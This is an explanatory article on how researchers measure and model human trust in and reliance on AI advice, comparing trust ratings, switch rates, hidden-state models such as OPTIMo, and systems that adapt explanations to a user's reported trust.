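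Akash and colleagues included a separate state for workload, which they inferred from response times. To keep the model simple, they assumed that workload affects only how long people take to respond and trust affects only whether they accept the recommendation. As a result, someone who accepts a recommendation because they are too tired to study seven thermal images counts as trusting it. They acknowledge that trust and workload may influence each other.

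How a state changes can provide some evidence of whether its name fits. Trust should fall when a person follows advice that turns out to be wrong. In the study by Li and colleagues, people in the high state were about 15 percentage points more likely to stay there after following correct advice than after following wrong advice. Workload would not explain this difference, and neither would a loss of self-confidence, which should make people more willing to accept advice.

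Other transitions fit the trust label less well. People in the low state were about 19 percentage points more likely to stay there after following correct advice than after following wrong advice. If the low state were simply low trust, correct advice should have helped them leave it. Li and colleagues note that correct advice seemed to raise trust only among people who had rejected it, and then only slightly. Chance or the small number of states might explain this result, but it is a reason to be careful about calling the states trust.

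### When the label matters

Some systems only have to predict whether a user will accept advice, not explain why. For example, a tool that prepares the next screen while a user is still deciding could use any method that predicts well, even one with no psychological interpretation. *Decoding AI's Nudge* points out that such black-box models adapt easily to different forms of AI assistance but reveal little about how people make their decisions.

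A state that predicts when people will take over from a robot can help guide the robot's behavior, whether or not that state is trust. Mangalindan and colleagues used their model to decide when the robot arm should ask for help. It never asked in easy trials, and in hard trials it asked unless the estimated chance of high trust was above 73%. Eighteen new participants worked with this robot and with one that never asked for help. Their median score was 84 with the first robot and 69 with the second, a statistically significant difference. Because the comparison robot never asked, the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from when the robot asked and how much from asking at all.

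Whether the label is correct matters when a system tries to change the state. If a doctor is rejecting good advice because she distrusts it, an explanation might help. If she is rejecting it because she has already examined the patient and is confident in her diagnosis, the explanation may only waste her time. Srinivasan and Thomason tested adapting explanations to users' reported trust. When trust was low, showing an explanation that supported the AI's answer reduced under-reliance by 13% to 31%, measured over cases where the user and the AI initially disagreed. Showing such explanations in every case made doctors' decisions less accurate. A system that mistook confidence for distrust would show explanations at the wrong times.

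Acting on the model can also change the behaviour it learned to predict. Akash and colleagues fitted their model to missions in which the robot always showed the same amount of information, then used it to vary the information from one building to the next. They acknowledge that the model could not account for how people react to such rapid changes. In tests with 197 new participants, the adaptive robots fell between robots that always showed the most information and robots that always showed the least, in both decision quality and speed. Designers could choose the balance between quality and speed.

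### Comparing estimates with reported trust

The most direct check on the label is to ask users about their trust and compare their answers with the model's estimates. Each time the robot arm finished a shelf, Mangalindan and colleagues asked users, "To what extent do you trust the automation in this scenario?", on a scale from 0 to 10. They did not use the answers to fit the model. When they grouped the model's estimates by rating, the median estimated chance of high trust rose with the rating along an S-shaped curve. They conclude that the hidden state corresponds to reported trust.

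The evidence is weaker than the smooth curve suggests. Nobody gave a rating below 3, so the curve runs through at most eight medians, and medians hide differences between people who gave the same rating. Estimates for the middle ratings varied widely. The curve is also almost flat at the top. On it, the chance of high trust rises from about 46% at a rating of 3 to 86% at 6, but only to 88% at 10. The model may therefore detect that someone has lost trust, but it can hardly distinguish moderate trust from complete trust.

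Srinivasan and Thomason tested whether five simpler methods could estimate trust ratings in AI-assisted decisions from the interaction history. They used 45 sessions of 30 problems each to set up the methods and another 30 sessions (900 problems) to test them. They correlated the estimates with the ratings and calculated F1 for detecting moments of high and low trust.

| Method of estimating trust | Correlation with ratings | F1, high trust | F1, low trust |
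|---|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy over the last five problems | .345 | .345 | .458 |
| AI's accuracy minus the user's initial accuracy | .248 | .382 | .500 |
| Running score of the AI's right and wrong answers | .434 | .495 | .447 |
| Running score weighted by the AI's confidence | .430 | .486 | .423 |
| Regression model of changes in trust | .509 | .392 | .498 |

The running score starts at 0 and moves part of the way towards 1 after a right answer and towards −1 after a wrong one. If it moves a fifth of the way each time, two right answers raise it to .20 and then .36, and a wrong answer lowers it to .09. Recent answers therefore count most. Weighting by confidence makes the score move further after answers the AI gave with high confidence.

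The best correlation, .51, means the estimates account for only about a quarter of the variance in the ratings. The regression model achieved this correlation but was poor at spotting high trust, possibly because regression tends to predict values close to the average. It can therefore follow the general rise and fall of trust without identifying the extremes.

The highest F1 in the table is .5, which could mean that half of a system's low-trust alerts are right and that it misses half of the moments when trust is low. If the system offered an explanation with each alert, half of its explanations would come when trust was not low, and it would offer none half of the times it was. Whether .5 is a good score also depends on how often trust is low. If users had low trust a third of the time, a system that assumed trust was always low would also score .5.

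The test hardly used people's choices, so these results do not show that choices are a poor guide to trust. The first four methods rely on whether the AI was right. One also uses the user's initial accuracy, and another the AI's confidence. None considers whether the user accepted the advice. Two users who see the same AI make the same mistakes will get identical values on both running scores, even if one follows every recommendation and rates her trust at 9 while the other rejects most of them and rates it at 3.

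A hidden Markov model would treat those two users differently from their first few disagreements with the AI. That could improve the estimates, but probably by less than the example suggests, since Spillner and colleagues found a correlation of only .25 between people's trust scores and their switch rates. A model that also uses the order of choices and outcomes might do better than a switch rate alone. To test this, researchers would need to fit the model to choices and then compare its estimates with trust ratings that weren't used in the fitting, as Mangalindan and colleagues did with the robot arm.

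## Choosing and combining the two methods

Trust ratings, reports of influence and switch rates measure different things, so the best choice depends on what a researcher or designer needs to know.

### A method for each purpose

Researchers comparing two interfaces in an experiment should use behaviour as the main measure. A good interface helps people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. A trust rating can't show whether this happened, because higher trust helps only when the AI is right. Researchers also can't assume that a new feature will help. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven found that a change to the AI's assistance improved people's use of advice, five found that it made it worse, and six found no clear effect. If the task suits asking participants for an initial decision, the main outcome should be the switch rate over initial disagreements,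 calculated separately for correct and wrong advice. Otherwise, researchers can run a one-step experiment and compare agreement rates between randomly assigned groups. A trust rating at the end of the session is a useful addition, but researchers shouldn't use it to choose the better interface.

An audit of an assistant already in use has to start from logs, which cover every user but often contain only indirect signs of reliance. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 exchanges in which a user replied to a chatbot's answer, and had a language model classify the replies. In 368,644 of them, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these cases. Biswas and Lin label the other 71.3% "accepting", which means only that the user carried on without a visible check. This group would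 include both users who confirmed the answer on another website and users who believed it immediately. Users who left without replying don't appear in the data. A human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the checks and challenges that the language model identified, but the review could not show how many it had missed.

*Verification Without Distrust* (2026) points out that chatbot users also rephrase questions, refine answers and combine parts of several replies. There may be no single recommendation to accept or reject, so logs are better for tracking changes than for measuring how much people rely on an assistant. If users challenge half as many answers after an update, the answers may have improved or users may have become less careful. To find out which, auditors can check a sample of answers for accuracy and ask some users what they did with the answers they received.

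A system that adapts to its user in real time needs an estimate of the user's trust before each recommendation, and usually needs both methods. The user's choices provide evidence all the time, but each one has several possible explanations. Ratings are easier to interpret, but asking for one every time would be disruptive. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), a robot clears a table with a person who can stop it. It starts with plastic bottles to build trust, and moves a wine glass only when its estimate of trust is high enough. If the person stops it from taking the glass, she may distrust the robot or prefer to carry fragile things herself. An occasional rating would help distinguish the two. A system can work without ratings if it only has to predict whether she will step in.

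To explain why people rely on advice, researchers have to ask them. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants who used the underlying evidence tended to score lower on subjective reliance, and one wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". From a log, researchers could tell that this person had opened the evidence, but not whether they did so out of doubt or curiosity. Since people can be wrong about their own reasons, researchers should treat such answers as hypotheses and test them. If distrust makes people check, telling a randomly chosen group that the AI is less accurate should make that group check more.

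The table summarises the trade-offs.

| Measure | Burden on the user | Informative cases needed | Main bias | What the number means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report of reliance on a piece of advice | One question per sampled case | Any answered case is informative, so a few can be enough | Limited insight into what influenced the decision | How much influence the user thinks the advice had |
| Rating of trust in the system | One question per sampled case | A few ratings give a level; tracking changes takes regular ratings | Personal use of the scale and carried-over answers | The user's attitude at that moment |
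| Two-step record | An extra decision in every case | About 94 initial disagreements for a standard error of five points, if the switch rate is near 60% | The initial decision can change reliance | The share of initial disagreements in which the user switched |
| One-step record or log | None | Many cases, plus an estimate of what users would have decided alone | Includes answers the user would have reached anyway | The share of all decisions that match the advice |

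### Asking about a random sample of cases

A study can combine the methods by recording behaviour in every case and asking questions in a random sample. For example, software might select one case in five, making each selection only after the user's final decision so that users can't prepare for the questions while deciding. In the sampled cases, users answer the question about reliance before they receive feedback and the question about trust afterwards. The researcher should also record the probability of being asked and any refusals to answer.

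Asking only after rejections, when something appears to have gone wrong, can misstate a user's average trust, even though it may seem more efficient. Suppose a user accepts 80 of 100 recommendations, and would rate her trust at an average of 7 out of 10 after accepting and 4 after rejecting. Her average over all cases is 6.4. A random fifth of the cases would include about 16 acceptances and four rejections, with the same expected average of 6.4. Asking only after rejections would give an average of 4, however long the study ran.

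If a system asks a user to rate her trust only after she rejects a recommendation, a trust model fitted to those ratings would treat them as typical and underestimate her trust. The ratings also couldn't show how trust relates to acceptance, because she rejected the recommendation in every rated case. She might even start accepting recommendations to avoid the question.

Researchers who are especially interested in rejections can ask about them more often, as long as they correct for it. If the computer asks after half of the rejections and a tenth of the acceptances, it will collect about ten ratings after rejections and eight after acceptances. Each of the ten then stands for two cases and each of the eight for ten cases:

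(10 × 2 × 4 + 8 × 10 × 7) / 100 = 6.4

Letting users decide when to answer can cause the same bias as asking only after rejections. Guo and Yang designed the Beta model for people who report their trust "at their own discretion", but tested it with ratings taken at fixed intervals. Their test therefore doesn't show how well the model works when people report mainly after something annoys them. Skipped questions carry a similar risk, so researchers should check whether users skip more often after one kind of decision. Even questions asked at random times might change behaviour, so some users should never be asked.

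### How OPTIMo uses both kinds of evidence

OPTIMo, which Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek introduced in 2015, is a trust model that learns from both behaviour and reports. *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016) describes it in detail. The model is designed for a person who supervises a robot and can take control at any time. In the main test, the robot was a simulated drone that followed coastlines, roads and other boundaries, and the supervisor could steer it with a gamepad.

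The model divides time into short windows, such as three seconds, and represents trust as a latent state between 0 and 1. Each kind of observation informs a different part of the model.

| Observation | When available | What it informs |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's performance | Every window | How trust is likely to change |
| Whether the supervisor intervenes | Every window | Whether trust is low or has just fallen |
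| An outside reason to intervene, such as a new target | Every window | Whether an intervention has another explanation |
| Reported change in trust (gained, lost or unchanged) | When the supervisor presses a button | The direction of the latest change |
| Absolute trust rating | Occasionally | The current level of trust |

OPTIMo first uses the robot's performance, scored from 0 to 1, to predict trust in the current window:

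expected trust = previous trust + b₀ + b₁ × performance + b₂ × change in performance

It then uses the other observations to favour the levels of trust that fit them best. For interventions, it uses this equation:

log-odds of intervening = c₀ + c₁ × trust + c₂ × change in trust + c₃ × outside reason

The model treats a button press as evidence about the latest change in trust, and allows for accidental presses. It treats a rating as the true level of trust plus random error with a standard deviation of about 0.1. If a window has no button press or rating, the model uses only the remaining evidence.

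In the equations Xu fitted to one participant, for example, expected trust rose by .0064 per window when the robot performed well, fell by .0118 when it first failed, and fell by .0089 in each further window until it recovered. With steady trust and no outside reason to intervene, the model gives this participant a 99.6% chance of taking over at a trust level of .80, but only about a 0.4% chance at .87. An intervention is therefore strong evidence that trust is low or has just fallen. But when the robot has to switch to a new target, the model predicts an intervention even at full trust, so an intervention then gives almost no information about trust. A model of medical advice could treat a hospital rule against a recommended drug as the same kind of outside reason.

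Xu tested OPTIMo on 21 robotics researchers, most of them graduate students. Each completed ten short sessions and rated their trust after each one. During the sessions, the gamepad vibrated to remind them to report changes in trust every 5 to 10 seconds. Xu fitted a separate model to each person's first five sessions and used it to predict the other five. Xu scored the predictions of ratings, interventions and button presses separately. When predicting one of these, the model wasn't given earlier test data of that kind. The table shows the root mean square error for ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

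| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| OPTIMo, one window per session | .12 |
| Lee and Moray's model, one version for all participants | .14 |
| OPTIMo, three-second windows | .16 |
| Lee and Moray's model, fitted to each person | .32 |

The version of Lee and Moray's model with an error of .14 also used a measure of performance that a working robot wouldn't normally have. For the participant described above, OPTIMo correctly predicted 72% of interventions and non-interventions and 70% of button presses. Those figures are hard to judge without knowing how accurate it would be to always guess the most common response.

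The test was also fairly easy because the last five sessions repeated the tasks from the first five, with the same person and robot. Xu chose at least one of the model's settings by comparing results on the test sessions, which tends to make the final error look smaller. Because the model could use button presses reporting gains and losses of trust when predicting ratings, its low error does not show that trust can be inferred from behaviour alone. Simply adding up the presses, with +1 for trust gained and −1 for trust lost, gave totals that correlated significantly with the ratings of eight participants, compared with seven for OPTIMo.

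### Why averaging the two estimates can mislead

A simpler way to combine reports and behaviour is to average them, giving more weight to the more precise estimate. Suppose a user's reports give an estimate of .70 with a standard deviation of .15, and her choices give .50 with a standard deviation of .17. The precision of each estimate is one divided by its standard deviation squared, or about 44.4 for the reports and 34.6 for the choices. The combined estimate is:

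(44.4 × .70 + 34.6 × .50) / (44.4 + 34.6) ≈ .61

Its standard deviation is 1 / √(44.4 + 34.6) ≈ .11, which is smaller than either of the originals.

This calculation is correct if both numbers estimate the same quantity without bias and their errors are independent. But if .70 is the user's trust and .50 is her probability of switching to the AI's answer, the average of .61 is too low to predict her next rating and too high to predict her next choice. The smaller standard deviation makes the result look more certain, and collecting more data would shrink that standard deviation further without making the average meaningful.

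Testing whether the two estimates differ significantly doesn't show whether they are noisy measures of one quantity or accurate measures of two different ones, because there is too little data. The difference is .20, with a standard deviation of √(.15² + .17²) ≈ .23, so it could easily be due to chance.

A better model keeps trust and reliance separate and estimates the link between them. It could have one equation for ratings and another for choices:

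rating = trust + reporting error

log-odds of switching = a + b × trust − c × self-confidence

Suppose a is 0, b and c are both 3, and the user's trust is .70. If her confidence in her own answer is also .70, she has a 50% chance of switching, so both original estimates were right. With the same trust, her chance of switching would be 77% if her self-confidence were .30 and 35% if it were .90. The average of .61 doesn't include her self-confidence, so it can't predict these differences.

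In this model, the weaker the link between trust and choices, the less a choice affects the estimate of trust. If b is close to zero, choices provide almost no information about trust, and the estimate depends on the ratings. A random sample of questions provides the data needed to estimate b because it includes ratings from cases where users accepted the advice and cases where they rejected it.

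Xu's results support keeping trust and reliance separate. When participants repeated the same tasks, their trust ratings changed significantly, but they intervened about as often as before. Their ratings were still related to how often they intervened. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) also treats trust and reliance as separate variables, in a study where people could change a decision after talking to an AI. Trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance (a standardised effect of .209), but people's position before the conversation was a stronger predictor (.479).

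In some models, trust and behavior are separate variables, but one completely determines the other. *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Verma and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that can ask its supervisor about her trust and then plan around the answer. In the paper's model, trust alone determines how often she checks on the robot, and trust and the robot's plan determine when she stops the robot. If she stopped checking because she was busy, a system using this model to infer her trust would estimate that it had risen.

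The equation for ratings may also need to allow for ratings that don't change. Biswas and colleagues treat a rating as a measurement of a belief and model it in two parts, first whether it changes and then by how much. The gap between an outcome and what the user expected helped predict both. But neither part can correct for a user who always exaggerates.

### Using reported trust to adapt advice

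Srinivasan and Thomason tested whether a system can give better help by adapting to how much the user trusts it. When a user's last trust rating was below 5 out of 10, their simulated AI added reasons why its answer might be right. When the rating was above 8, it added reasons why the answer might be wrong. Both low and high trust had caused problems in their first experiment. For example, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower.

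The reasons against the AI's answer reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23% when trust was high, and raised the accuracy of final decisions by 8% to 20%. These figures cover only cases where the user and the AI initially disagreed. The explanations may not have been the only cause, because in another experiment, making high-trust users wait ten seconds before their final decision also improved their use of advice. Showing low-trust users a message that the AI was "thinking" did not help much.

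Srinivasan and Thomason then replaced the simulated AI with a language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, and had two groups of 30 people answer science questions. The model generated ten answers to each question, with its reasoning. The most common answer became its recommendation, and the share of the ten that agreed became its stated confidence. In the adaptive group, low-trust users saw reasoning that supported the recommendation, and high-trust users saw reasoning for the other answer if the model had produced any. The results again cover only initial disagreements.

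| Trust before the decision | Measure | No adaptation | Adapted advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Under-reliance | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Above 8 | Over-reliance | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Below 5 or above 8 | Final accuracy | 58.4% | 67.8% |

These are large improvements, but adapting the advice can change users' later trust. The people and questions in the "below 5" row may therefore differ between the two groups, even if the groups were alike at the start. Comparing all cases avoids this problem. In an earlier experiment with the simulated AI, adapting to both low and high trust gave the highest accuracy across all initial disagreements.

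The approach also requires users to rate their trust after every question, which few people would do in everyday use. Inferring trust would be less reliable, since none of the five estimators that Srinivasan and Thomason tested had an F1 score above .5. If a system detected half of the moments when trust is low, and explanations reduced under-reliance by 21 percentage points at those moments, as in the language model trial, the average reduction over all low-trust moments would be only about 10 points. Explanations shown at the wrong times could also do harm.

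The loss might be smaller than this, because the experiments don't show how much timing matters. Srinivasan and Thomason compared adapted explanations with explanations in every case and with none, but not with the same number of explanations at random times. If random timing worked almost as well, the benefit would come mainly from showing explanations sparingly, and an accurate estimate of trust would matter less. Designers should test random timing before they build a system to infer trust.

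### Checks before relying on a model

Before fitting a model to real users, researchers should check that it can recover known parameters from simulated users. Each simulated user should get as many cases and questions as a real user will. In some of the simulations, trust should have no effect on choices. If the fitted model still shows a link between trust and choices in those simulations, it would probably show one in real data too, whether or not the link existed.

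OPTIMo shows why this check matters. It describes each person with ten numbers. In the equation for interventions, the participant described earlier had weights of 131, −157 and −9,887. Such extreme values often mean that very different weights would fit the data almost as well. The model might still predict interventions accurately, but the weights are not good evidence of the person's character.

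Researchers should next check how well the model predicts choices and reports that were not used to fit it, scoring the two separately. A user might make 100 choices and give only 20 ratings, so a single combined score could be good even if the model predicted ratings badly. To find out what behaviour reveals about trust, researchers should also hide the user's other trust reports when predicting a rating. They should compare the model with simple guesses, such as that the user will repeat her last rating or make her most common choice. If the model predicts choices well but ratings poorly, they shouldn't call its latent state "trust".

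Researchers can check whether combining the methods was worthwhile by refitting the model twice, once without the choices and once without the reports. If including the choices doesn't improve predictions of held-out ratings, the choices add no useful information about trust in that setting.

Finally, researchers should test the model on new users and on a changed AI. For new users, they need to hold out each person's data in turn, because predicting a person's later sessions from her earlier ones is easier than predicting what a new person will do. For a changed AI, they can fit the model while the AI is right 80% of the time and test it when accuracy falls to 60%, or when the AI starts making a different kind of mistake. Developers update real assistants frequently, so after an update they can keep asking a small random sample of users about their trust and compare the answers with the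 model's predictions. If the errors grow, the assistant should stop adapting its advice until the developers have refitted the model.
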